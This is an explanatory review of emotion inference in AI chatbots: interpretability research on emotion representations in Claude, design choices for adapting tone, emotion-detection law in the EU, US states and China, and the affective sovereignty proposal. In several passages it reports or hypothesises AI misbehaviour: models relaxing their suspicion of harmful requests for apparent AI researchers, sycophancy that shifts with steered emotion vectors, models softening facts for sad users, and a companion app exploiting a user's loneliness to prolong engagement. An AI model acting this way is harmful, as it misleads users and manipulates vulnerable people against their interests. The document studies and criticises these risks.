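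Choi and colleagues also altered the model's activations until the decoder's output changed, for instance from female to male. When the decoder read every layer of the model, the model's replies shifted in the same direction, so the decoder was reading something that affects behaviour. But the tests covered traits such as gender, religion and occupation, not emotions, and used two fairly small models.

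Two studies that aren't about mood also show that a company's written rules don't cover all the ways its model adapts to users. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) found that models infer demographic traits from context and act on them. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues report that newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5, can become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when the user appears to be a well-known AI researcher.

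### How one model represents emotions

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied emotions directly, in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, with 1,200 stories for each emotion. They then recorded the model's activations as it processed the stories and calculated

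vector for sadness = average activation for sad stories − average activation across all emotions.

Sofroniew and colleagues removed patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text, and could then measure how strongly any passage activated the sadness vector. Changing the model's activations along such vectors changed its behaviour, including how often it was sycophantic. The researchers stress that this doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

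The representations distinguish the user's emotion from the tone of the coming reply. The researchers wrote eight messages that called for a reply in a different emotional tone, such as a complaint that the last response was useless. Emotion readings at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly (0.11) with those just before the reply. The readings just before the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with its emotional tone, compared with 0.59 for the earlier readings. The model doesn't simply mirror the user, and tends to prepare a calm reply to criticism. The "loving" vector also rose before the reply in all eight cases, so some of Claude's warmth doesn't depend on the user's emotion.

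In conversations between two people, Claude used one set of representations for the emotions of whoever was speaking and another for those of the other person. The same two sets appeared whether the speakers were a user and an assistant or just "Person 1" and "Person 2". Claude therefore seems to track a user's emotions much as it would a story character's. The second set also appeared to mix the other person's feelings with how the current speaker might react to them.

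These readings can be far from the user's own account. In one test, a user writes that they feel really great because they have taken Tylenol (paracetamol) and their pain has gone. When the researchers raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, a "terrified" vector became more active, although the user still said they felt great. The vector reflected the danger of the situation, which is useful for choosing a reply, but it would be wrong to take it as a reading of the user's mood.

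### A model's belief and the user's feeling

A decoder that reads a model's representation of a user's emotion can show researchers what the model has inferred, but not whether the inference is correct.

Suppose a model infers that 100 users are angry, and 60 of them are. A perfect decoder would report "angry" all 100 times, correctly describing the model's belief each time but the user's emotion only 60 times. Improving the decoder can't raise that 60, because the errors are in the model's inference. The gap between 73 and 61 per cent in the Transluce study shows the same problem with real users. The researchers there could compare the model's belief with the gender users had given in a survey, but even a self-report is only a proxy for what someone feels during a single message.

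Sofroniew and colleagues also tried to build a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, for emotions that a speaker feels but doesn't express. They wrote dialogues that each began with an introduction stating the characters' emotions. On held-out dialogues in which the character hid the emotion, the probe identified it 76 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent by chance. In ordinary documents, though, the passages that activated the probe most had little emotional content. The researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues. A company that saw only the 76 per cent figure could mistake such a probe for a detector of hidden feelings.

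Decoders are still useful for oversight. If an assistant keeps apologising to people who write in short sentences, a decoder could show whether the assistant has represented them as angry or has only learned to apologise. A developer could then correct the cause, even without knowing how any particular user felt.

### Reasons to adapt

People often adapt to one another's moods, and many expect the same from a system that talks. Berrick and Gray think companies are personalising their chatbots mainly because users want it. They also report that some researchers consider understanding a person's current emotional state essential in mental health tools.

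Tone can also affect how much a person understands. According to D'Mello and colleagues, anxious thoughts can use up working memory, the limited capacity for holding information in mind. A frightened person who asks about a medicine may therefore take in more from two short sentences than from a page of caveats. In the AutoTutor experiment, beginners learned more from the tutor that encouraged them, which gives this argument some support.

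A flat tone also affects the user. In one message from the study of Claude, a user says their dog of fourteen years died that morning and they don't know what to do with his things. A reply that just listed charities that accept used pet beds would be accurate, but most people would find it callous. The user has described the loss, so acknowledging it requires very little inference. The example therefore supports responding to evident distress much more strongly than it supports searching for distress in a message about code.

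The trials support adaptation only under certain conditions. AutoTutor's benefit depended on how much students knew and how long they had used it. Its detector also used images of their faces, which a text-based assistant doesn't have.

### What can go wrong

Errors in emotion inference can fall disproportionately on a small group of users. Suppose 90 per cent of users write in the chatty style that a detector was trained on, and it wrongly labels 5 per cent of them as angry. The other 10 per cent write tersely, and it wrongly labels 30 per cent of them as angry. The overall rate of false labels is 7.5 per cent, which may look acceptable, but the terse writers receive 40 per cent of the false labels. They may be writing in a second language, or their friends and colleagues may all write that way. Testing mainly on university students, as in the studies that Liu, Li and colleagues reviewed,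 could easily miss this.

The best-documented risk, at least in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, is that the system softens facts. The effect was largest when users expressed sadness, so the worst answers went to the people the friendly tone was presumably meant to help. A user who is sad about a diagnosis needs correct medical information at least as much as anyone else.

A system that adapts to a user's emotion can also treat adults as fragile, even when everything it says is true. If someone mentions that they have been crying and then asks for the five-year survival rate of their cancer, an assistant that responds with general words of hope instead has decided for them that they can't cope with the number. Some patients don't want to know, but this person has asked for the figure. A gentle doctor could check that they want it now and, if so, give it and explain what it does and doesn't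 predict.

### Using mood to hold attention

A company can also use what it infers about a user's mood for its own benefit. Berrick and Gray point out that companies know personalisation can increase engagement and lengthen sessions. They warn that tailored messages and notifications can create strong bonds between users and AI companions (chatbots designed for friendship or romance), and that this may lead to addiction. Children and people in a poor mental state may be especially at risk. Human-like personality carries related risks, including manipulation and emotional dependence, even if the system remembers nothing about the user.

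A companion app might infer at midnight that a user is lonely and about to log off. It could say goodnight and suggest calling a friend tomorrow. It could also say that it will be sad alone and ask whether the user really has to go. Both replies adapt to the same inference, and the second is more likely to keep the user online if that inference is correct. Greater accuracy therefore does not protect against manipulation and may make it more effective.

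If a company trains its app to maximise time spent, replies that exploit loneliness will score well even if nobody intended them. User ratings might not reveal the problem, since a lonely user may enjoy being told they were missed.

Choi and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that personalisation is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. Most people would probably accept a shorter answer given because they seemed rushed, but few would accept an appeal to their loneliness that the company chose to delay their logging off. The rule is harder to apply to someone who knows that the app flatters them and likes it anyway. It also requires the company to disclose its goal, because users can't endorse a purpose they don't know about.

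Berrick and Gray describe these risks without measuring how common they are. The objection is strongest for products that earn more the longer people stay. A company that charges for the finished work of a coding assistant has less reason to prolong a conversation, though it may still want customers to renew.

### Four designs for one message

Developers can choose a design between adapting everything and adapting nothing. Four such designs would handle the message "Fine. Whatever. Just give me the code" as follows.

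| Design | Reply |
|---|---|
| Adapt the tone but never the facts | A brief apology for the delay, then the code and any warnings |
| Respond to what the user said | The code and any warnings, with no comment on mood |
| Ask | "Just the code, or notes as well?" |
| Let the user set the style | Whatever the user chose earlier, such as code without explanations |

AutoTutor came close to the first design, because its emotional rules controlled the encouragement and not the hints. This separation is harder with language models. Ibrahim and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to preserve the facts when it rewrote the training replies, but the models trained on those replies still made more mistakes. A developer who wants this design has to test it, and can do so without knowing how anyone feels, for example by sending the same question with and without a sad remark and comparing the answers.

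Changing the tone of a reply can also change the information in it. "This command permanently deletes the table" and "you might want to be a little careful here" could both introduce the same line of code, but the user would learn what will happen only from the first. The test should therefore check that the code is the same and that every warning is still there and means the same thing.

Responding to what the user said works best in the example, because sending the code is right whatever the user feels, while an apology helps only if the assistant has guessed the feeling correctly. This also works for some dangerous messages. The person who took 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol stated the dose, so the assistant can warn them about it without inferring any emotion. It works less well when the danger is only implied, as in OpenAI's rope example. Designers can make an exception for such cases with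 a crisis rule that acts on weaker evidence.

Asking replaces a guess with an answer, but it costs the user time. Let p be the probability that the assistant's guess is wrong, L the cost of a wrong guess and Q the cost of a question. Asking is worthwhile when

p × L > Q.

Suppose a user takes 20 seconds to answer a clarifying question, and an assistant that doesn't ask guesses wrong half the time. If a wrong guess means the user spends 10 seconds skipping an unwanted explanation, guessing wastes 5 seconds on average, so the assistant should just send the code. If it means the user spends two minutes on an unusable answer, guessing wastes 60 seconds on average, so the assistant should ask. A wrong guess could do much more harm to the patient who wants a survival rate, so a short question about how much detail they want is easily justified.

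The assistant's question should be about the reply the user wants. Asking "Are you angry with me?" makes the user discuss their feelings with a coding tool, and an honest answer still wouldn't tell the assistant whether to include notes. Nie and colleagues found at Meta that users often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a question, so companies that train on approval may also discourage questions by accident.

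A style setting avoids the need for inference. Someone who always wants code without commentary can choose that once, and the assistant doesn't have to interpret a reply like "Whatever". But a user who turned off explanations in March may need one in June, and many people never open the settings. A chosen style can also affect accuracy. Even an instruction to be warm increased errors in some of Ibrahim and colleagues' tests, so a company that offers a "friendly" option should test factual accuracy with that option as well as with the default.

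Settings don't show what the model has inferred on its own. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) proposes showing users the chatbot's internal model of them. It argues that asking a chatbot to explain its reasoning doesn't work, because language models often give convincing but false accounts of how they reached an answer. In the coding example, a display that read "user: angry" would show a user who was only tired why the chatbot kept apologising, and give them a reason to correct the label.

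## Laws that forbid, limit or require emotion detection

Developers can't choose freely among these designs, because some laws forbid emotion detection and others require it. The European Union's AI Act bans it in workplaces and schools, but the ban mostly doesn't cover emotion inferred from text. Illinois bans it in therapy. New York and California require companion chatbots to respond when users express suicidal thoughts, and China has special rules for chatbots that offer sustained emotional contact.

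### The European ban

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, unless the system is intended for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. National market surveillance authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing it. Pingen (2025) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's annual worldwide turnover.

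*Recital 44* in the Act's preamble gives two reasons. The first is "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion detection, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person isn't consistent. The second is the imbalance of power at work and in education. Unlike a shopper, an employee or pupil who dislikes the cameras usually can't leave.

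In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on how it interprets the ban. "Workplace" includes job interviews, volunteering and online work, and "education" ranges from schools to vocational training. The exceptions for medical and safety uses are narrow. Therapeutic systems must be certified medical devices, and "safety" means protecting life and health, not property. An employer can't use emotion recognition to look for burnout or depression. It may measure stress in someone who handles dangerous chemicals, but can't use the results to judge that person's work.

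The guidelines also limit the ban to biometric data, which is personal data derived from someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as their face, voice, gait or heartbeat. The ban doesn't mention biometric data, and refers only to AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person". The Commission takes the limit from the Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system", so that all the Act's rules on emotion have the same scope. The recital supports this reading, because it describes the dangers of systems that use biometric data. But the guidelines don't bind the courts, so a judge could read the ban more widely.

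### Three systems under the ban

| System | What it analyses | Under the Commission's reading |
|---|---|---|
| A camera that scores pupils' attention | Faces and eyes | Banned |
| Software that infers a worker's mood from typing rhythm | Keystrokes | Banned |
| A chatbot that sorts a worker's messages by mood | Words | Outside the ban |

The camera is the simplest case, because the guidelines give inferring students' interest and attention as an example of a banned use. But a school may track pupils' eyes during an online exam to see whether they are looking at hidden notes, provided the software doesn't also infer anxiety. Fatigue counts as a physical state rather than an emotion, so a system that labels a pupil as falling asleep may be legal, while one that labels the pupil as bored from the same drooping eyelids is not.

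This would affect the tutoring software that D'Mello and colleagues describe. The emotional version of AutoTutor used students' faces and posture, so a European school couldn't require it. Someone could still choose to use a similar program at home, since the guidelines exempt a language-learning app that infers emotions unless an educational institution makes students use it.

The law counts typing rhythm as biometric because it records how a person moves, but it doesn't count the words that person types. In Carlier and colleagues' study, the two were equally weak evidence of emotion, so a difference in accuracy can't explain why the law treats them so differently.

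The chatbot is outside the ban as long as it uses only words. An employer could have it label "Fine. Whatever. Just give me the code" as angry, but would break the law if the software also considered how fast the worker typed. The guidelines give a milder example of permitted text analysis, a system that identifies the tone of an article, but they also state that systems are out of scope if they infer emotions only from non-biometric data.

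Other rules still apply to the chatbot. If the employer uses the chatbot's labels to evaluate staff, the system may be "high-risk" under the Act's employment provisions. Member states can also pass laws that protect workers better. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a system the Act doesn't ban may still be illegal under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

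### Customers, companions and the 2026 amendment

Outside work and education, emotion recognition from biometric data is legal but classed as high-risk, which brings duties such as testing and documentation. A call centre may analyse a customer's voice for anger, for example to help staff cope with difficult calls, but not the voice of the employee taking the call. It may use such a system to train staff only if the results never reach the people who decide on pay and promotion.

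The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) apply this to newer products. Chatbots that offer companionship through language aren't specifically high-risk, but one that infers emotions from voice or video calls might be. A companion app could therefore become high-risk by adding a voice mode, even though its users say much the same things to it. A smartwatch that monitors mood is high-risk even if only its wearer sees the result.

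Since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses an emotion recognition system must also inform the people exposed to it. William Fry's *Part 2* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the example of a video game that tracks players' emotions and shows a prominent notice before play begins. This duty depends on the same definition, so it doesn't require a company to tell users that it infers their mood from what they type.

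In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act. It banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, with effect from 2 December. It left the emotion ban unchanged but postponed the high-risk duties for emotion recognition to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt from those duties unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. A call centre that installs voice analysis in 2026 could therefore use it for years without meeting the Act's testing standards.

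The amendment also strengthens enforcement. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, can inspect the companies it oversees and require them to give it access to their systems and explain how those systems work. It must publish its decisions against these companies.

### The Budapest Bank decision

A Hungarian case shows that privacy law could stop emotion detection even before the AI Act. Budapest Bank recorded its customer service calls. Every night, software searched the new recordings for keywords and guessed each customer's emotional state. It ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and employees chose whom to call back to find out what was wrong. The bank kept the results for 45 days.

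Hungary's data protection authority ruled against the bank on 8 February 2022. Its summary, published by the European Data Protection Board as *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), lists several faults. The bank hadn't told customers about the analysis and gave them no way to object. The bank's own assessment had found a high risk to customers' rights, but the protections it listed had not been put into practice. The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing customers' emotions and fined it about €650,000. CMS, a law firm, still lists this as Hungary's highest GDPR fine.

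The authority remarked that the results of AI processing are difficult to confirm and may be biased. But it did not list a breach of the GDPR's accuracy principle, and the bank would have broken the same rules if its software had identified every angry customer correctly. The callbacks could have served as a check on the software, since employees asked customers about their dissatisfaction.

The bank had a sensible reason to look for unhappy customers, and a callback seems a fairly mild consequence for them. The consequences for staff may have been more serious. According to CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine*, the bank also used the results to rate the quality of their work. An employee whose customers were angry about a new fee might have scored badly even if they handled the call well.

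Today the AI Act would treat the analysis of customers' voices as high-risk and ban similar analysis of employees' voices. If the bank had analysed written chats instead, the Act's rules on emotion recognition wouldn't apply. The GDPR still would, and failing to tell customers would be just as serious a breach of it.

### Illinois: no emotion detection in therapy

Illinois passed its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025. The Act bars licensed therapists from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states", make therapeutic decisions independently, or communicate with clients as part of therapy. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

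Unlike the European ban, the Illinois rule isn't limited to biometric data. A therapist who used a language model to look for signs of anxiety in a client's diary would seem to break it. Lawmakers wanted qualified professionals to deliver therapy, and the Act leaves the professional responsible for judging how a client feels.

The Act does allow AI to help with administrative work and, with safeguards, with records and therapy notes, but it can be hard to separate note-taking from emotion detection. Software that transcribes "I've been crying all week" only records the client's words, but if it summarises the session as "client appears depressed", it has arguably detected a mental state.

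The main objection is that the ban also covers uses that might help. Ringwald and colleagues' models tracked some of the daily changes in people's negative emotions from short diaries. The models are too inaccurate to replace a therapist's judgment, but they might still help a therapist who sees a client once a week decide which days to ask about. But a therapist can also ask the client how the week went, so the ban does less harm in therapy than it would where nobody is available to ask.

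### New York and California: a duty to respond

A user may tell only a companion chatbot that they are suicidal. New York and California passed laws on such chatbots in 2025. In *Are We Still Rational Actors?*, Xin, Shen and colleagues (2026) link these laws to public controversy over suicides by underage users and to the lawsuits Garcia v. Character.AI and Raine v. OpenAI.

New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators of AI companions to have a protocol for "detecting and addressing suicidal ideation or expressions of self-harm". When the companion detects such an expression, it must refer the user to a crisis service. California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service "if the user expresses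 suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm".

Both laws apply to what users express, which makes them easier to follow than a duty to detect how users feel. A court can read the transcript and decide whether the user expressed a suicidal thought, though it would still have to decide whether jokes, song lyrics and fiction count. The laws are meant to cover messages like those of Sophie Rottenberg, who told ChatGPT that she was suicidal. They would not cover someone who hides their intention completely.

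The required response is also mild enough to suit a detector that raises many false alarms, since operators don't have to alert a relative or call the police. But the laws give companies a reason to scan every conversation.

Neither law covers every chatbot. Both exclude systems that a business uses only for customer service, and a tool that only writes code isn't a companion in the ordinary sense. So the same suicidal message could trigger a legal duty in one product but not in another.

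Xin and colleagues think the two laws don't go far enough. They argue that companion chatbots can gradually weaken a user's ability to decide freely, which a notice at the start of a conversation can't prevent, and they want regulators to look for risks that build up over the whole relationship. They also find that existing American law and bargaining with the industry limited how far the two states could go in regulating emotional addiction or protecting adults as well as minors. A rule against growing dependence would also require companies to detect it, which is harder than spotting a suicidal message.

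### China: emotions and dependence

China's draft rules asked companies to detect dependence. The Cyberspace Administration of China published them on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026. They covered AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with people in China through text, images, audio or video.

The draft required providers to be able to recognise a user's state and assess their emotions and how dependent they were on the service. If they found extreme emotions or addiction, they had to intervene. If a user explicitly raised the prospect of suicide or self-harm, a human had to take over the conversation, and the provider had to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

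The most intrusive step therefore required an explicit statement by the user, which is the clearest evidence. It is less clear that providers can meet the duty to assess dependence, since OpenAI's classifiers failed to identify the people who began Phang and colleagues' trial more dependent on the chatbot. A Chinese provider might do better with data on how long and how often people use its service. But those data may not show whether a lonely person who chats for three hours a night is dependent or just enjoys it.

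The Cyberspace Administration and four other government bodies published the final rules on 10 April 2026, as Order No. 21 in the translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), and they took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that offer *sustained* emotional interaction, a word missing from the draft's definition, so a bot that answers one question about a bill should fall outside them. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* classes Article 10, which concerns what providers must possess, as a design requirement. The detection duties described above come from the draft, but companies must follow the final wording.

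Officials presented the rules as a way to promote the industry while controlling its risks. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists users' emotional dependence among those risks, along with cybersecurity and information security.

Two Chinese legal scholars, Dong and Wang (2026), support special regulation but criticise the final rules. They argue that the rules define central concepts poorly and use only one criterion to decide which groups are vulnerable. They propose also considering users' mental condition and requiring a risk assessment in advance. Their proposal could protect an adult in crisis whom an age limit would miss. But a provider can't give people in a poor mental state extra protection without first identifying them, so either users must disclose a diagnosis or the provider must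 infer one.

### What proof of accuracy the laws demand

None of these laws sets a minimum sensitivity or specificity for detecting emotion.

| Law | Evidence of accuracy | Who must hold it |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban at work and in education | None, since even an accurate system is illegal | Nobody |
| EU high-risk rules, from December 2027 | Documented tests and a stated level of accuracy | The developer, for regulators and independent assessors |
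| GDPR, as applied to Budapest Bank | No fixed level, but the bank had to justify its analysis and reduce the risks | The bank, for the data protection authority |
| Illinois | None, since therapists can't use even an accurate system | Nobody |
| New York | No test results, only "reasonable efforts" to detect and respond | Nobody in particular |
| California | "Evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts | The operator, which reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027 |
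| China's draft | No fixed level, but larger providers had to assess how they identified users at high risk | The provider, which had to report to the regulator |

The European high-risk rules come closest to requiring a real test of emotion detectors, but they don't specify what the results should be compared with. A company could compare its voice analysis with listeners' labels of the recordings, find close agreement and report high accuracy. But El-Tawil and colleagues found that models trained on such labels can match speakers' own ratings poorly. A regulator who saw only the company's figure could easily think the system could accurately detect how customers felt.

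California's reports will have a different weakness. Operators must state how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous year, but that count doesn't show how well they detect suicidal thoughts. Suppose two companies each report 50,000 referrals. One may have found nearly everyone who expressed a suicidal thought, while the other missed half of them and reached the same total through false alarms. The requirement for evidence-based methods might help, but the established methods are mostly questionnaires and interviews, which ask the person directly. It isn't obvious what would make a classifier that reads messages evidence-based in the same sense.

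A regulator could learn more by requiring companies to have clinicians label a random sample of conversations, including ones the system didn't flag, and to report the system's errors. This would be expensive because suicidal messages are rare. Clinicians would also disagree about some messages, and more people would see private conversations. But it would test whether the system detects what users expressed, which is what New York and California require.

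### Is text a gap in European law?

*Interpretive Authority*, an essay on a Springer Nature site, argues that the AI Act deals mainly with emotion read from faces, voices and bodily signals, and addresses inference from text much less directly, although text has become a central way for people to interact with AI. The essay's main concern is that people may come to accept a system's account of their feelings over their own, and it argues that users should be able to contest such an account.

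The evidence supports at least part of this criticism, because the recital's scientific doubts apply to text too. Readers who labelled the emotions in social media posts often disagreed with the people who wrote them, and ordinary typing revealed almost nothing about people's moods. The imbalance of power is also the same whether an employer analyses a worker's voice or their messages. Biometric analysis can be more intrusive, since people can control their words more easily than their faces. That is a good reason to regulate it more strictly, but not to exclude text from the ban.

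Some laws still apply to text. The GDPR has no special rule on emotion, but it applied to Budapest Bank and also covers written messages. The AI Act bans some harmful manipulation and exploitation of vulnerable people, whatever kind of data a system uses. A companion app that inferred loneliness from someone's messages and used it to keep them online might break that rule if the harm were serious enough.

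Defenders of the narrow ban can reply that a wider one would also prohibit crisis detection. A law against inferring emotions from any text in any setting could stop OpenAI from looking for suicidal users, something New York and California require companion chatbots to do. *The Empathy Ban*, an article for businesses, supports strict limits on emotional AI but would still allow crisis triggers by default.

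This reply is much weaker against a proposal to extend only the existing ban on emotion inference at work and in education. That extension would not affect ChatGPT's monitoring of people at home. A school's chatbot could probably still respond to a pupil who described a suicide plan, because the ban has an exception for protecting life. But the Commission reads that exception narrowly and excludes the detection of depression, so a school might have to ignore weaker signs. Lawmakers who extended the ban would need to write a clearer exception for crises.

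A bigger difficulty is that language models infer emotions as part of reading. Sofroniew and colleagues found representations of a user's emotions inside Claude, although nobody had asked it to classify them. A ban on inference from text could therefore cover almost any chatbot an employer provides, including one that only answers a curt message briefly. Restricting what employers do with the inference would be more practical. A coding assistant could still answer "Fine. Whatever. Just give me the code" with the code alone, but the employer couldn't have it send a manager a weekly count of the worker's angry messages.

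## Giving the user the last word

Limits on how employers may use inferred emotions don't settle whose account counts when a user disagrees with the system. A coding assistant might label "Fine. Whatever. Just give me the code" as angry when the user was only tired. Ryan SangBaek Kim, a researcher on AI and emotion, proposes that the user's account should prevail. Kim calls this principle affective sovereignty, the right of people to remain "the ultimate interpreters of their own emotions".

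Kim's essay *Who Gets to Say How You Feel?* traces the idea to a job candidate. Software had analysed her video interview and rated her enthusiasm low. She told Kim that she had been nervous, and that restraint is a sign of respect in her culture, but the label was already in her file and she had no way to contest it. A more accurate system might have avoided the low rating, but it still wouldn't have given her a way to respond.

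Kim published a short declaration, *Affective Sovereignty*, in 2025 and turned it into a technical design in a 2026 article in *Discover Artificial Intelligence*. The design relies on five safeguards, which might work as follows in a coding assistant.

| Safeguard | In a coding assistant |
|---|---|
| Override | The user can replace "angry" with "tired", and the assistant then acts on "tired" |
| Abstention | The assistant ignores mood when it has too little evidence |
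| Consent | The assistant infers mood only if the user has agreed |
| Limits of scope | The assistant may use the label to shorten a reply, but not send it to a manager |
| Audit | Someone can check which labels the assistant assigned and whether corrections changed anything |

### How the system decides

Kim's design has the system minimise ordinary prediction error, a penalty for contradicting what the user has reported, and a penalty for coercive or deceptive influence on the user's emotions.

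A hypothetical example shows the effect of the override penalty. Suppose a detector puts the probability of anger at 80 per cent, but the user has written "I'm not angry". A wrong label carries a penalty of 1 point, and asking a question carries a penalty of 0.5 because it interrupts the user. The example involves no manipulation, so the third penalty is zero.

| Choice | Prediction error and interruption only | With an override cost of 2 |
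|---|---|---|
| Treat the user as angry | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Accept the user's report | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Ask | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Without the override cost, the cheapest choice is to disregard what the user wrote. With it, the cheapest choice is to ask.

If the override penalty were only 0.2, treating the user as angry would have a loss of 0.4, which is still the lowest of the options. In this example, the user has the last word only if the override penalty is at least 0.5, the loss from asking a question. Below that, what the user says still counts heavily, but a very confident detector can override it.

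Kim's design also includes fixed checks, in a procedure called DRIFT (Dynamic Risk and Interpretability Feedback Throttling).

1. The system infers an emotion and estimates its own uncertainty. If the uncertainty is too high, it doesn't act on the inference.
2. It compares the planned action with a machine-readable policy, the Affective Sovereignty Contract. The contract records the user's preferences and the rules for the setting, such as which emotions the system may ask about, how often it may interrupt and whether emotion inference is banned there.
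3. It checks the action for coercion.
4. If a check fails, the system hands the question to the user, who can confirm, correct or decline its reading.

Kim argues in *The Machine Is Certain* that a user's correction should change what the system remembers and does later, not just soften its next reply.

### What the simulation measured

Kim proposes three measures of whether a system respects the user's account. The Interpretive Override Score is how often the system contradicts the user's self-report. The After-correction Misalignment Rate is how often it repeats a mistake the user has corrected. Affective Divergence compares the emotions the model infers over time with those the user reports.

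Kim ran a simulation with ten random seeds, and DRIFT improved both measures reported in *Who Gets to Say How You Feel?*

| | Without DRIFT | With DRIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive Override Score | 32.4% | 14.1% |
| Repeated mistakes after correction | 36.4% | 13.2% |

However, the system deferred about 70 per cent of decisions to the user, which left it fewer chances to contradict anyone. The essay doesn't specify whether the score counts all decisions or only those the system made itself. If it counts all decisions, deferring 70 per cent of them at random would have cut the score from 32.4 to 9.7 per cent, which is better than the 14.1 per cent DRIFT achieved. If it counts only the system's own decisions, the fall to 14.1 per cent is a real improvement, because the checks must have picked out the safer cases.

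Kim has also defined the score in two ways. *When Good Design Becomes the Problem* defines it as the share of turns in which the system interprets the user's emotions before the user does, and Kim credits the improvement to a notice and an opt-out. The two definitions measure different faults, since a chatbot that tells a sad user "You sound sad" before they have mentioned it has pre-empted them without contradicting them.

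Kim sees the high rate of deferral as a form of respect. That may be right for a diary app, but someone who sends a coding assistant 50 messages a day won't want 35 questions about their mood. The contract's limit on interruptions would presumably block most of them, and the assistant would then have to answer without using mood.

The score may miss some influence entirely. Kim cites a Stanford study of companion chatbots in which 36.3 per cent of the chatbots' messages restated the user's own words in a more polished form. Suppose a user writes "I don't know, kind of heavy" and the chatbot answers "So you're feeling overwhelmed". The reply may have cut short the user's search for the right word without clearly contradicting them. Kim acknowledges that no current measure captures this.

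The evidence for the proposal is thin. The simulation had no human users, and the article describes a study with 48 people only as planned. Kim also points to a later analysis of 351,734 relationship narratives, in which a language model expressed a narrower range of emotion than people did, but that analysis doesn't test whether users benefit from having the last word. Most of the writing on affective sovereignty is conceptual and by Kim. The main contribution by anyone else comes from Keito Inoshita of Kansai University, who has been emailing Kim about the idea, so outsiders have done little to test it.

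### Inoshita's epistemic gap

In the June preprint *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, Inoshita (2026) argues that the limits of measurement would keep even a very good detector from earning the authority that Kim reserves for the user.

Inoshita defines a message's "meaning distribution" as the share of annotators, drawn at random from a population, who would give it each label if they all had the same instructions, list of labels and context. Suppose 40 per cent would label a message confused, 40 per cent disappointed and 20 per cent neutral. There are two kinds of uncertainty about that message.

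Reducible uncertainty comes from asking too few people. Five annotators might happen to split four to one, which would give the impression that nearly everyone agrees, and asking more people would correct it. The irreducible uncertainty is the split itself. A million annotators would measure the 40–40–20 split very precisely, but whichever label a detector chose, at least 60 per cent of them would have chosen another.

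Small panels also make a message look less ambiguous than it is. One measure of ambiguity, the Gini–Simpson index, is the chance that two random annotators choose different labels. Here it is

1 − (0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2²) = 0.64.

The index averages only (1 − 1/n) × 0.64 when calculated from the votes of n annotators, or about 0.51 for five. Inoshita derives the general result from Jensen's inequality, under which the average of a concave function can't exceed the function of the average. The shape of the distribution is even harder to recover. If five readers each choose one of GoEmotions' 28 labels, at least 23 labels get no votes, and nobody can tell which of those would have been popular with a larger panel.

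Inoshita's "epistemic gap" is the difference between a detector's confidence and what it has recovered about an individual message. Kim illustrates it with the message "Fine. It is what it is", which a detector labels as sadness with 97 per cent confidence. The detector could be right that most annotators would choose sadness, even if 45 per cent would choose something else.

The size of this gap depends on what the detector learned to predict. A properly calibrated detector trained on individual votes should report about 55 per cent for that message, which would reveal the split. Inoshita proposes measuring how often high confidence coincides with a split meaning, but leaves this for future work. Most of the preprint's empirical support comes from studies that Inoshita co-authored, including the comparison of language models with GoEmotions readers.

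### From a limit on measurement to a right

Inoshita doesn't try to derive a right from statistics alone. The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Some messages have a split meaning distribution, and no number of annotators will merge it into one label.
2. With realistic numbers of annotators, nobody can reliably estimate the split for a single message.
3. When a system can't in principle recover a quantity, nobody should treat its output as the authoritative value. Inoshita calls this the principle of interpretive non-delegation.
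4. The person who has the emotion has the best access to the context that gives it meaning, and a wrong label from outside can distort how they understand themselves.
5. Therefore the final authority to interpret the emotion belongs, by default, to that person.

The first two premises are statistical and the third is a norm. Inoshita defends the norm with an example: nobody should use a kitchen scale marked only in whole grams to settle a difference smaller than a gram. That seems right, but the scale's limit doesn't make the customer's word final. A limit on measurement can be a reason not to let the machine decide, but it doesn't by itself give the user that authority. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the fourth premise.

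The statistical premises also have problems. Non-delegation applies to what a system can't recover *in principle*, but researchers can fix a shortage of annotators with more money. If 40 per cent of annotators would choose a label, a random sample of 1,000 would estimate that share to within about 3 percentage points, so researchers with enough annotators can recover the distribution. When annotators are split, there is no single correct label to recover.

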